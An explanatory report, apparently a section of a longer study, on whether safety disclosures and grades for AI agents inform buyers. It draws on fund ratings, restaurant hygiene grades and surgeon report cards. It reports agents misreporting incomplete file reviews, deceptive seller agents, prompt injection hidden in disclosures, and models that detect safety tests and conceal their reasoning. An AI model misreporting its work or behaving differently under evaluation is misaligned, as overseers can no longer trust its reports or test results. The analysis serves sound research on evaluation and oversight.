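*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that directly compared short and detailed notices about AI. Participants read short news articles that an AI model had helped to write. Everyone began with four articles with no notice. In two later sessions, one group saw a single line about the use of AI, and another saw a paragraph of about 60 words that also described human review and gave an address for reporting errors. Participants could spend a token to see an article's source, and after each session they decided whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

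| | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in lifestyle articles, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Share of sessions after which people would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The detailed notice lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not in political ones. About two-thirds of participants still preferred it. Of the 11 who preferred a one-line notice, eight suggested adding an option to see more detail.

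Prajod and colleagues analysed only 34 of the 40 people they recruited, so the overall drop in subscriptions with the detailed notice could be chance. Because everyone saw the articles without a notice first, boredom or practice might also explain some of the change. Perhaps most telling, the researchers excluded the other six because they had missed or not read the notice in at least one session, although it was at the top of the page and they had been told to read it.

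The findings that detail prompts more checking and that readers want a short notice with more detail available could plausibly apply to AI agents. The effect on trust is harder to apply, because the notices reported that AI had been used, not how well it had performed, and readers of a lifestyle article have very little to lose. The experiment also didn't test whether the detailed notice helped people tell good articles from bad ones. That matters for agents because a disclosure should lead fewer people to subscribe to an unsafe one.

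### Can a few expert readers protect everyone else?

Perhaps most people don't need to read disclosures. Economists have long argued that a minority of careful buyers can protect the rest, because a company that would lose enough of them by offering bad terms will offer good terms to everyone. Bakos and colleagues trace the argument to work from the 1970s and set out its conditions. The market must be competitive, careful and careless buyers must want the same things, and the company must be unable to tell them apart. There must also be enough careful buyers, and in a numerical example from the original theory, a third of buyers was enough.

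One or two readers in a thousand can be too few to give a developer a financial reason to improve its product. Suppose a developer has a million subscribers who each pay $240 a year, and better privacy protection would cost it $5 million a year. If 0.2% of subscribers read the disclosure and leave, the developer loses $480,000, far less than the protection would cost. About 2.1% would have to leave before the protection paid for itself. Bakos and colleagues did a similar calculation for software companies that could offer maintenance and support. They found that the companies would do better to lose every reader than to offer it, and that this would probably hold even with ten times as many readers.

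Securities markets need far fewer people to read disclosures because all buyers pay the market price. If an analyst notices a worrying new lawsuit in a company's annual report and sells the shares, the price falls. Someone who buys the next day pays less without having read the report. The analyst makes a profit, so reading is worth the time.

Even there, the protection can arrive late. In *Lazy Prices*, Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2020) compared the wording of American companies' quarterly and annual reports over two decades and found that changes predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies. Investors who bought shares in companies that mostly kept the same wording, and bet against those that changed it, could have earned up to 1.88% a month more than the usual measures of risk would explain. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate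 Reports?*, gives a lower figure of 0.34% to 0.58% a month when larger companies count for more.

Share prices didn't move when the annual reports came out, but did move later, when the same information appeared in the news or in earnings. Anyone who bought in the meantime paid too much, even though the warning was public and professionals could have made a lot of money by reading it. Annual reports had also become more than six times longer between 1995 and 2014, which probably made the warnings easier to miss.

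The price of an AI agent subscription does not drop when an expert finds a flaw, so the finding helps other users only if the expert warns them or gets the developer to fix the flaw.

Journalists can do both, and the false tip in Philadelphia became national news. But an invented murder witness makes a much better story than a rise from 2% to 4% in the success rate of hidden instructions. The email user also has to see the article and realise that it is about her agent.

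Insurers have a stronger reason to read disclosures, because they pay for the losses. An insurer that covers a thousand firms with the same invoice agent can spread the cost of one careful reading across all of them. A firm that knows nothing about AI could then compare the risks of two agents by how much they cost to insure. For now, insurers have little data on losses from agents, so they have little basis for setting different premiums. They also can't protect someone whose email agent causes a loss she isn't insured against.

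Large buyers probably have the most influence on developers. In the example above, one business customer worth $6 million a year would outweigh 2,000 careful subscribers. If such a customer gets the developer to fix the model, everyone who uses it benefits. Outside testers can have the same effect, as when OpenAI supplied a safer version of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio complained about an early one.

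But a developer knows who its large customers are. It can give a bank stricter approval rules and a promise about the bank's data while leaving everyone else with the default settings. A bank may also care little about what matters to the email user, and the shop isn't a customer. The shop might do better to rely on a payment company, which could turn away badly behaved agents on behalf of thousands of shops.

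Expert readers also depend on what developers publish, and most developers in the 2025 index had published no safety results. A large buyer can demand the results privately, but if it has to sign a confidentiality agreement, it can't share them. Publishing the results would let journalists, insurers and smaller buyers use them too, even if the email user never opened the document.

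## Whether software can read disclosures on people's behalf

The email user may never open a system card, but an AI model can read one in a minute or two. A machine reader, meaning software that reads disclosures and advises or decides for a relying party, could therefore remove the overload problem. It could read every field, apply its user's priorities and return a single verdict for that user.

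In the earlier example of Agents A and B, the email user tells her software that her agent won't be able to send anything without her, so the software gives Excessive Agency a weight of 5% and recommends Agent A. The firm tells its software that its agent will release payments, so the software sets the weight at 40% and recommends Agent B. Both recommendations are as quick to read as a grade, and neither user has to accept a rater's weights.

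### Smart disclosure

In *Smarter Information, Smarter Consumers* (2013), the economist Richard Thaler and Will Tucker of the behavioural science nonprofit ideas42 made a similar argument nine years before ChatGPT came out. They thought consumers should know what they are getting and be able to compare products, which would leave regulators with less need to interfere. The US government's version of the idea, "smart disclosure", meant releasing complex data in "standardized, machine-readable formats". ideas42 expected such data to lead to "choice engines", services that help people find a suitable product, as Kayak does for flights.

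The British version, midata, focused on customers' own records of their banking, energy and mobile phone use. A website can use someone's phone records to work out what each tariff would cost that person. Similarly, the firm could give a machine reader last year's invoices and get an estimate of what each agent's errors would cost on that mix of invoices.

Flights are an easy case, though, because they differ in a few respects that everyone measures the same way, and passengers soon notice if a plane leaves an hour late. An agent's user may never find out that a published error rate was wrong.

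### How well language models read

*Bloated Disclosures*, an early finance paper by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023), no longer supports the case for having software read disclosures. It reported that ChatGPT's summaries of company documents were much shorter than the originals and explained the stock market's reactions better, but the researchers withdrew it in October 2025 after one of them tried to replicate the key results and could not.

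In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested about 600 documents from large American companies, half sections of quarterly filings and half transcripts of investor calls. A language model cut each document to roughly 4% of its length. Another model then judged the company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish, once from the full text and once from the summary. For the filings, the judgement changed in 31.5% of cases when the model read the summary and in 7.0% when it reread the full text, so most of the changes came from the summary.

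The summaries tended to keep the headline results and drop the caveats. Facts that put a result in context made up 25% of the filings but only 9% of the summaries. Restoring the missing context returned 37% of the changed judgements to the original, compared with 16% to 19% when random or routine facts were added instead. Telling the model to preserve context lowered the rate of changed judgements from 31.5% to 21.2%.

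The experiment mostly used small, cheap models, and its benchmark was the same model's judgement from the full text, which could itself be wrong. But the summaries lost context like "the safeguards were off" and "there were only 43 runs", so a machine reader should probably decide from the whole disclosure instead of a summary.

The software also has to open the whole disclosure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on 12 models by asking them to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Every set was short enough for the model to take in at once. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent skipped at least one file, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent gave a misleading report,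 either claiming a full review or not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened everything.

Claude Fable 5 did best, but it opened every file in only 47 of 100 runs. This is less worrying for short records like those in the AI Agent Index, whose 45 fields come to about 600 words per agent, than for system cards, which can run to 150 pages. Smyth and colleagues found the skipped files by checking the log of what each agent had opened, and an ordinary program could do the same check before a user sees the verdict.

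### What the format must contain

Software can't use a fact that nobody disclosed, however thoroughly it reads. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a test of how well merchants' websites serve AI agents, opens with an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The page gives a nightly rate that includes a mandatory charge, but it doesn't mention tax, so the agent can't tell whether the stay fits the budget even after reading everything.

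A standard format would at least make the gap obvious. For AI agents, it would need the following parts.

| Part of the record | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Fixed fields, with a separate entry for "not tested" | The software mistakes a missing result for a good one, or compares results that measure different things. |
| Versions of the model and the agent | Buyers apply an old result to a product that has since changed. |
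| Dates of the test and of expiry | Nobody knows when to stop relying on the result. |
| Test conditions, including permissions, safeguards and number of runs | A result with full safeguards looks comparable to one without them. |
| The tester's name and digital signature | A developer can alter a result or invent a tester. |

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It shows who issued the record and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the tester did good work.

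The number of runs matters because agents' results are often unstable. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, gave five agent configurations the same 108 tasks. Depending on the configuration, between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed score band over five runs. On another benchmark, they considered only 42.2% of 180 recorded passes trustworthy, mainly because of this instability. A disclosure field that contains only "passed" would hide the instability from software as well as from people.

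### Agent cards and registries

Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that lets agents find and work with each other, each agent already publishes a machine-readable "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protocol covers how agents communicate and leaves trust to whoever uses it.

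Agent cards also don't clearly separate an agent's own claims from those that someone else has confirmed, according to *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026). If software chooses agents by their claimed quality, the most dishonest agents get the most work. Not every agent exaggerates. *EAIR* (2026) compared how agents rated their own ability when bidding for tasks with how well they did alone. An agent with a commercial role overrated itself the most, while a generalist with its own incentive was about right on average.

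ERC-8004, a proposed standard for listing agents on public blockchains, is designed to add outside evidence. It has three registries. The first identifies each agent and links to a file about its services, the second collects scores from clients, and the third is meant to hold independent checks of the agent's work. Xiong and colleagues examined the registries on three blockchains from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file and at least one live service. The registry for independent checks, the only one that resembles a tested disclosure, was not yet running.

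The client scores were nearly worthless. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups of fake accounts. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that more than 98% of the feedback included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, and that one top score could lift the median rated agent above a threshold of 90. If the shop's software admitted every agent with a score above 90, an attacker could get an agent admitted for a few cents.

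### A verdict for shopping agents

Trusted Shops, a German company that certifies online shops, takes responsibility for its own records. Its protocol gives shopping agents signed facts about a shop, and for a time it followed the principle "facts, not scores". In March 2026, the company's *ADR-010* added an optional verdict on whether the agent should proceed, be cautious or decline. The table shows a shortened version of the sample record in that document.

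| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Purchase |
| Issued | 23 March 2026, 14:30 UTC |
| Expires | 24 March 2026, 14:30 UTC |
| Signals | A list of separate verified facts |
| Action | Proceed |
| Safe to purchase | Yes |
| Reasoning | A verified German business, operating since 2019, with 4.2 stars from 1,247 reviews and a way for buyers to seek redress |
| Signature | Trusted Shops' digital signature |

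This record describes a shop, but a similar one could describe a visiting agent to the shop. The verdict is also a summary rating, but for machines. Trusted Shops made the exception because agents in e-commerce experiments performed better with a summary suited to their purpose. The document doesn't report how much better they performed. Still, the result counts against the overload argument, which assumes that software can work from the facts alone. Others are also building ratings for machines. For example, Hashgraph Online's *HCS-25*, an unfinished standard, defines how to calculate trust scores for agents.

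The Trusted Shops verdict depends on what the agent is about to do, so the same shop could get "proceed" for an ordinary purchase and "caution" for an expensive one. This partly reflects the user's priorities. The agent can also ignore the verdict and use the facts instead.

### Writing for the machine

Companies have been adapting their reports to software for years. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. In 2011, two finance researchers published a list of words that tend to be negative in financial documents, which became a leading tool for programs that measure a report's tone. Companies that expected many machine readers then began avoiding the words on the list. Cao and colleagues found no such change for an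 older, general list of negative words, which suggests that these companies were writing for the software.

Current language models don't just count words, so avoiding words on a list would achieve less today. But a developer could test several drafts of a disclosure on the most popular models and publish the one that gets the best verdict.

An agent's provider could also hide an instruction in the disclosure, such as an order to recommend its agent, and software reading the text might follow it. Trusted Shops had avoided free text because of this risk, known as prompt injection. When it allowed some in the verdict, it decided to write the text itself, limit the reasoning to 500 characters and sign the result. It considered using only flags and fixed choices, which would have avoided the risk entirely, but natural language had worked best for the agents in the experiments.

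For Agents A and B, the safer option seems good enough. An ordinary program can calculate their weighted totals from the pillar scores, so no language model has to read the developer's prose. A language model would only help the email user choose her weights.

### Shared errors and interested sellers

If most people use the same few models, they will share those models' mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that some models' summaries made companies look better than the full documents did, while others made them look worse. Merging in a second model's summary lowered the rate of changed judgements for filings from 31.5% to 25.6%, which suggests that part of the error was specific to one model.

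Suppose 1,000 firms each choose between a safe agent and an unsafe one, and the software that reads disclosures for them is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 100 firms pick the unsafe agent, and its developer loses most of the business. If all the firms use the same model and it makes the same error for all of them, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 pick the unsafe agent. The average number of bad choices is the same, but firms that share a model, or rely on a single influential rating, all make the mistake together, and none gets a different answer that might make the others suspicious.

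The company that makes the machine reader may also sell one of the agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer both general assistants and agents, so a user who asks ChatGPT about an OpenAI agent is relying on the seller's own product. The answer could be biased even if nobody intended it, and a slight bias would be hard to notice. A firm choosing between two agents could test for bias by submitting the same disclosures again with the developers' names swapped. If the reader recommends the same developer both times, the firm should use a different reader.

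### Can agents tell who is honest?

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect evidence on how well agents judge the parties they deal with. It simulated a second-hand market of 100 AI agents and told 20 of them to exploit the others, for example by listing goods they didn't own. Among the deals those sellers agreed, the share that went through even though the item was unavailable or its condition was overstated rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. Yet across all the tested agents, the share of deals that both sides confirmed hardly fell, from 86% under ordinary instructions to 83%.

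The buyers evidently rarely backed out, but they also had poor information. When a buyer inspected an item, the simulation returned the quality stored with the listing, so even a careful buyer might have missed an exaggeration. Wang and colleagues estimated that if inspections had always revealed exaggerations and buyers had then refused the goods, completed deals would have fallen from 70% to 56%.

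*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o, a much older model, for both buyers and sellers. Buyers saw a product's advertised quality and the seller's past ratings but learned its true quality only after paying. The sellers found ways to exploit the ratings. Deception fell in another version of the market, where a seller could back a claim with a deposit that it would lose if a buyer challenged the claim and it proved false.

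A developer could back a disclosure in the same way, for example by placing a deposit that it would forfeit if an independent tester found that its agent obeyed hidden instructions far more often than the disclosure stated. Software can easily check that a deposit exists, but neither experiment shows that it can recognise a dishonest report. The experiments also did not ask agents to choose between products using safety disclosures, so it is unclear how often they would pick the safer one.

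### How much of the overload problem is left

Software can make disclosures cheaper to read. Spending five hours on a system card would have cost the email user $300, for an expected gain of $50. If software can read it for a dollar, she should use it, even if it captures only part of that gain. Software can also weight the scores by her priorities, at least when the records are short and the scores comparable, because this takes only arithmetic.

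Missing results are a bigger obstacle, because developers of 25 of the 30 agents in the index did not disclose internal safety results, and software cannot read what was never disclosed. But it can treat every blank as a bad sign, which the guessers in the laboratory experiment often failed to do. If enough buyers used software that did this, developers with decent results would have more reason to publish them. The software would need a fixed list of fields to check, because without one it could overlook omissions just as a person could.

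The firm can have an accountant check the machine reader's verdict against the disclosure before signing a contract. The shop doesn't have time for that check, so its software should accept only signed records from testers the shop already trusts. The email user gets a verdict based on her own priorities, which is better than a general grade, but she can't easily check it, so she has to trust the machine reader much as she would have trusted a rater.

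## How people, companies and AI models respond to simple grades

Almost anyone can read a letter grade at a glance, so a summary rating avoids most of the problems that keep people from using disclosures. But it may not help people choose better, and companies and models may behave differently once a grade matters. Nobody appears to have published a study of how people choose between AI agents with safety grades. The best evidence comes from investment funds, restaurants, surgeons and nursing homes, where researchers could compare behaviour before and after simple ratings were introduced.

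### Globes and fund investors

On 1 March 2016, Morningstar, an investment research company, began rating more than 20,000 mutual funds on sustainability. It ranked each fund against similar funds and gave five globes to the best 10%, one globe to the worst 10%, and two to four globes to the rest. In *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (2018), Hartzmark and Sussman tracked where investors moved their money over the next 11 months.

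Morningstar's globe ratings contained almost no new information, because funds already published their holdings and investors could already look up the company scores that Morningstar averaged. Before the ratings came out in March 2016, money had flowed at similar rates into the funds that would later get one globe and those that would get five. Afterwards, the five-globe funds gained about 4% of their size and the one-globe funds lost about 6%. Hartzmark and Sussman estimate that the ratings brought $24 billion to $32 billion into five-globe funds and took $12 billion to $15 billion out of one-globe funds.

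Morningstar also showed each fund's exact score and percentile rank in smaller text beside the globes, but investors mostly ignored this detail. Funds with two, three and four globes attracted about the same amount of money, although these funds made up the middle 80% of the ranking.

Nearly identical funds on either side of a grade boundary attracted quite different amounts of new money. In June 2016, for instance, one emerging-markets category had 265 funds and the top 26 got five globes, so the 27th got four. Across all categories, funds that just missed five globes took in less new money each month than funds that just made it, a difference of about 0.6% of fund size. Slipping from two globes to one reduced new money by about 0.4% of fund size a month. Investors still gave the ranks some weight, since the very lowest-ranked funds lost more money than other one-globe funds.

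### Shortcuts that grades encourage

People who sort products by category treat everything with the same grade as equal and exaggerate the difference between neighbouring grades. They also pay most attention to the extremes. A buyer who sorted models this way using EuroSafeAI's grades would see no difference between one with 71 points and one with 76, because both have a B.

People also treat one good score as a sign of others. Hartzmark and Sussman asked business students and online participants about funds with different numbers of globes. Both groups expected funds with more globes to earn higher returns and carry less risk, although the globes measure neither. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which a good feeling about something replaces separate judgements about its qualities. Over 11 months in the real market, Hartzmark and Sussman found no evidence that five-globe funds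 earned better returns, though that is a short time in which to detect a difference.

Readers also supply their own meaning for a vague label. When Hartzmark and Sussman asked 482 people what "sustainability" covers in business, 79% included the environment, and no other answer reached 50%. Morningstar's rating also counted social issues and how well companies were run. "Safety" is at least as vague. The email user might see a high score on Artificial Analysis's Safety Index and assume her messages will stay private, but the index leaves out privacy.

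Investors also seem to rely on Morningstar's older star ratings without correcting for factors that simple performance figures omit, such as how strongly a fund moves with the market. Suppose the stock market rises by 20% in a year. A fund that moves twice as much as the market should rise by about 40% even if its manager has no skill, so a return of 30% is poor. A cautious fund that moves half as much should rise by about 10%, so a return of 15% is good. An investor who looks only at returns will pick the first fund.

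In *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?*, Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2019) found that investors followed past returns and Morningstar's star ratings, with no sign that they adjusted for any known kind of market risk. According to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2019), the stars explained the difference in flows between top and bottom funds better than every risk model the researchers tried. The 2022 version of the paper puts more weight on simple performance chasing, so the stars may matter partly because they summarise past returns.

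When many people follow one rating, they also tend to act together. Until June 2002, funds with the same investment style tended to have similar star ratings. In *Advice-Driven Demand and Systematic Price Fluctuations* (2020), Ben-David and colleagues show that this led investors to move money into and out of whole styles, which moved share prices. Many bond investors likewise relied on AAA ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. People who follow a popular grade for AI agents could act together in the same way.

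### A changed choice may not be a better one

The globes clearly changed what investors did, but whether they improved investors' choices depends on what the investors wanted. Investors who wanted more sustainable holdings probably got them, although some ratings near the boundaries between grades were arbitrary. Those who bought five-globe funds for higher returns had no good reason to expect them.

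In the earlier example, RiskRubric's planned weights favoured Agent B, while the email user's priorities favoured Agent A. If the grade persuaded 30% of users with her priorities to switch from A to B, a study of sales would show a large effect, even though each of them would have made a worse choice.

An experiment could directly measure whether grades help people choose a suitable agent. Researchers would test several agents on particular jobs, then ask participants to pick one for a given job. Some participants would see a grade, some would see the test findings and some would see only the brand. The researchers would then compare the share of each group that picked the agent best suited to the job. A survey that asked only whether a grade made people feel more confident would not be enough, because a misleading grade can also do that.

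### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

The good reputation of restaurant hygiene grades comes largely from Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county passed a rule requiring restaurants to display their latest inspection result in the window. It took effect in January 1998, although some cities in the county adopted it later. A score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their score instead of a letter.

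In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that customers responded to restaurant hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no detectable effect on its revenue. Once restaurants had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to about 90, but the cards did not cause most of the increase. In July 1997 the county dropped a subjective part of the inspection, which added about 8 points, and a smaller change in March 1998 added another 2.3. Jin and Leslie credited the mandatory cards with 4.4 points, but that increase could also reflect inspectors becoming more lenient once a few points affected a restaurant's income.

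So Jin and Leslie looked for evidence that inspectors could not influence. They found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California, which suggested that the kitchens really were cleaner. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, report that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after this finding was published. In 61% of the policy debates they identified, someone cited the fall in illness as a reason for grading.

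### The outbreak before the grades

Ho and colleagues had believed the result themselves. They began to doubt it while planning a randomised trial in Seattle, because hospital admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. They then extended the Californian hospital data from five years to 26 and added records of reported illnesses.

The longer record showed one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which hit Southern California and peaked around 1994. Its main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers responded with testing and vaccination, and infections fell across the region for the rest of the decade. Jin and Leslie's data began in 1995, after the peak, and they compared Los Angeles with the whole state, including the north, which the outbreak had mostly not reached.

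Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak and no restaurant grades. The table shows reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people.

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced grades | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues also ran Jin and Leslie's method on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The estimated effect was about the same there.

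The method had a second flaw. Jin and Leslie used other digestive disorders as a comparison, because cleaner restaurants shouldn't affect illnesses such as ulcers. Let F be the change in food-related admissions after grading and D the change in other digestive admissions, both on a logarithmic scale. The effect of grading should then be

(F<sub>Los Angeles</sub> − F<sub>elsewhere</sub>) − (D<sub>Los Angeles</sub> − D<sub>elsewhere</sub>).

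When Los Angeles is compared with the rest of Southern California, the change in admissions for food-related illness (F) was −0.19 in both places, and the change for other disorders (D) was 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere, so the effect is close to zero. But Jin and Leslie's model assumed that both kinds of admission followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, which gave an average change of −0.05 for each. Because this understated the fall in food-related illness there and hid the rise in other disorders, the same data produced an effect of −0.28, or a fall of about 24%.

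Jin and Leslie replied in 2019 that illness did fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accepted that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have made restaurants safer across the region.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, point out that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline began in 1994. The supposed effect of grading also appears at full strength everywhere in the first three months of 1998. But by Jin and Leslie's own count, restaurants had no card to display for about 85% of that time, because inspectors hadn't reached them yet. Contaminated eggs are a much more convincing explanation.

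Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so there is still good evidence that customers noticed the grades and that scores rose. But without the finding that illness fell, it is unclear how much of the rise in scores reflected safer food.

### Grades in other cities

New York City had used a point system for restaurant inspections since 2005 and began posting letter grades in 2010. Firestone and Hedberg (2018), in *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA*, found that salmonella infections then fell by 5.3% a year compared with the rest of the state. This suggests that posting a grade can reduce infections in a way that keeping a score on file does not. But the city had also changed how often it inspected restaurants, increased the risk of fines and offered more training. Infections in the surrounding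 counties fell almost as fast as in the city, by 7.5% a year compared with 8.8%. This might be because commuters ate in the city's cleaner restaurants, or because the whole region shared some other cause, as in California.

Inspectors can also make grades less reliable. The Transparency Policy Project cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

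San Francisco tried a narrower approach with the review website Yelp. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that posting hygiene scores on Yelp lowered intended purchases at low-scoring restaurants by 12% compared with higher-scoring ones. The researchers then added a warning only to the pages of restaurants with poor conditions, which lowered intended purchases by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another. A warning for the worst agents might also help the email user, and it wouldn't require a rater to decide whether a good agent deserves an A or a B.

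### Surgeons who turned away the sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, first by hospital in New York and later by surgeon in both states. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons who examined the patients could see risks that the states' data missed. Surgeons could therefore improve their published results by turning away risky patients.

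A hospital's published death rate can fall while more people die. In an invented example, a hospital has 100 healthier patients, of whom 2% die after surgery, and 50 very sick patients, of whom 10% die with surgery and 20% without it.

| | Operates on everyone | Turns away 40 of the sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among healthier patients after surgery | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Deaths among very sick patients after surgery | 5 of 50 | 1 of 10 |
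| Deaths among very sick patients without surgery | None | 8 of 40 |
| Death rate on the report card | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| Total deaths | 7 | 11 |

Several early studies of New York's report cards found large improvements, but they looked only at patients who had surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied elderly heart attack patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they had surgery, and compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states.

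The report cards helped patients end up at hospitals better suited to their condition. But surgery also shifted towards healthier patients, costs rose, and results got worse, especially for the sickest. A University of Bristol summary of the work by Dranove and colleagues says that hospitals gave severely ill patients less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said that the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. Dranove and colleagues studied only the first few years of the report cards, and hospitals may have improved their care later.

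These report cards published death rates rather than letter grades, so a structured disclosure could cause the same problem. An invoice agent could reduce its published error rate by sending every difficult invoice back to a person. A firm using the agent may want this, but it should ask what share of invoices the agent sends back as well as how many it gets wrong.

### Nursing homes that report on themselves

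The US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars. Inspectors visit each home and set an initial rating, and the home then reports its own staffing and quality figures. According to Brookings, these figures can add or remove up to two stars, so a home that inspectors rate at three stars can reach five. Brookings also cites studies in which, after the government released the ratings, one-star homes lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained more than 6%. Homes therefore have a lot to gain from reporting flattering figures. Yaraghi, Han and Gopal argue in *Five star ratings for sub par service* that the self-reported figures are prone to inflation and make the ratings misleading.

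A New York Times investigation later found that many homes had done this. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing homes are gaming CMS star ratings system* reports the investigation's findings that some homes overstated their staffing and failed to report accidents, and that inspectors had cited at least 2,400 of about 3,500 five-star homes for patient abuse or problems with infection control. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Nursing home data blemishes the ratings*, a reprint of the investigation, adds that residents of five-star homes were about as likely to die of Covid-19 as residents of one-star homes.

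The comparison of deaths is weaker evidence than it looks, since a home's risk also depended on how widely the virus was spreading nearby. The false reports cast more doubt on the ratings. If a rater of AI agents accepted developers' own test results, developers would also be tempted to report falsely, particularly if nobody repeated the tests.

### Qualities outside the grade

Measures of quality usually improve once they are published. Restaurants' inspection scores rose, death rates among surgeons' patients fell and nursing homes reported better staffing. The qualities these measures were meant to track improved less reliably. Only the surgery case provides good evidence that something outside the measure got worse, but there is reason to expect this more generally, since effort spent on one quality is not available for another.

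Suppose a developer has ten engineers to divide between improving an agent's resistance to hidden instructions and improving its honesty about finished work, and each quality scores 25√e when e engineers work on it. With five engineers on each, both qualities score 56. If a rating then covers only resistance to hidden instructions and the developer moves four engineers to work on it, that score rises to 75 while honesty falls to 25. Buyers see a large improvement in the rating, which doesn't show that the agent now often misreports its own work.

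Including both qualities in the rating helps only if the weights are reasonable. In this example, the developer gets the best overall score when

e<sub>1</sub> / e<sub>2</sub> = (w<sub>1</sub> / w<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>.

If the weights are 80% and 20%, the developer gets the highest rating by putting 9.4 engineers on the first quality and 0.6 on the second. It neglects the second quality far more than the weights suggest, because moving engineers to the first keeps raising the rating up to that point. The example leaves out work that improves both qualities at once. It also assumes that the developer would employ ten safety engineers with or without a rating, but a rating might persuade it to hire more.

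### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, just as a restaurant can clean its kitchen when it expects an inspector. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Tests often contain clues, such as an invented company, unusually tidy files or a temptation placed where the model will find it. Models have also learned from text that describes safety tests.

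According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a news page, OpenAI said in early December 2026 that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. The UK AI Security Institute had already raised the same concern about the improvement Anthropic reported in models newer than Claude Mythos 5.

Testers often check the reasoning a model writes before it acts for signs that it has recognised a test, but this method is becoming less dependable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model may therefore recognise a test without mentioning it.

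The effect on a score can be large. Let f be the rate at which an agent misbehaves in real use, g the rate when it recognises a test, and q the share of test runs in which it does so. If it behaves normally in the other runs, the tester will measure

m = (1 − q) × f + q × g.

Suppose an agent misbehaves 10% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but only 1% of the time in tests it recognises. If it recognises 60% of the test runs, the tester measures a misbehaviour rate of 4.6%. If the next version recognises 90%, the tester measures 1.9%. The measured rate falls by more than half, although the agent misbehaves just as often in real use.

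Evaluation awareness harms both formats, since a structured disclosure would repeat the 1.9% and a rating would turn it into an A. A disclosure can at least state how often the model mentioned being tested and how closely the test resembled real work. The firm with the invoice agent could also check the result by having an accountant review a random sample of invoices the agent handled during ordinary work. The email user and the shop have no such sample, so they depend on someone else to watch the agent in real use.

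### Training towards a known test

Developers can also raise a score without making the agent much safer. If the test questions are public, a developer can train the model on them, or copies may end up in the training data by accident. A developer can also write thousands of similar questions and train on those, which may teach the model something useful, but only about that kind of situation.

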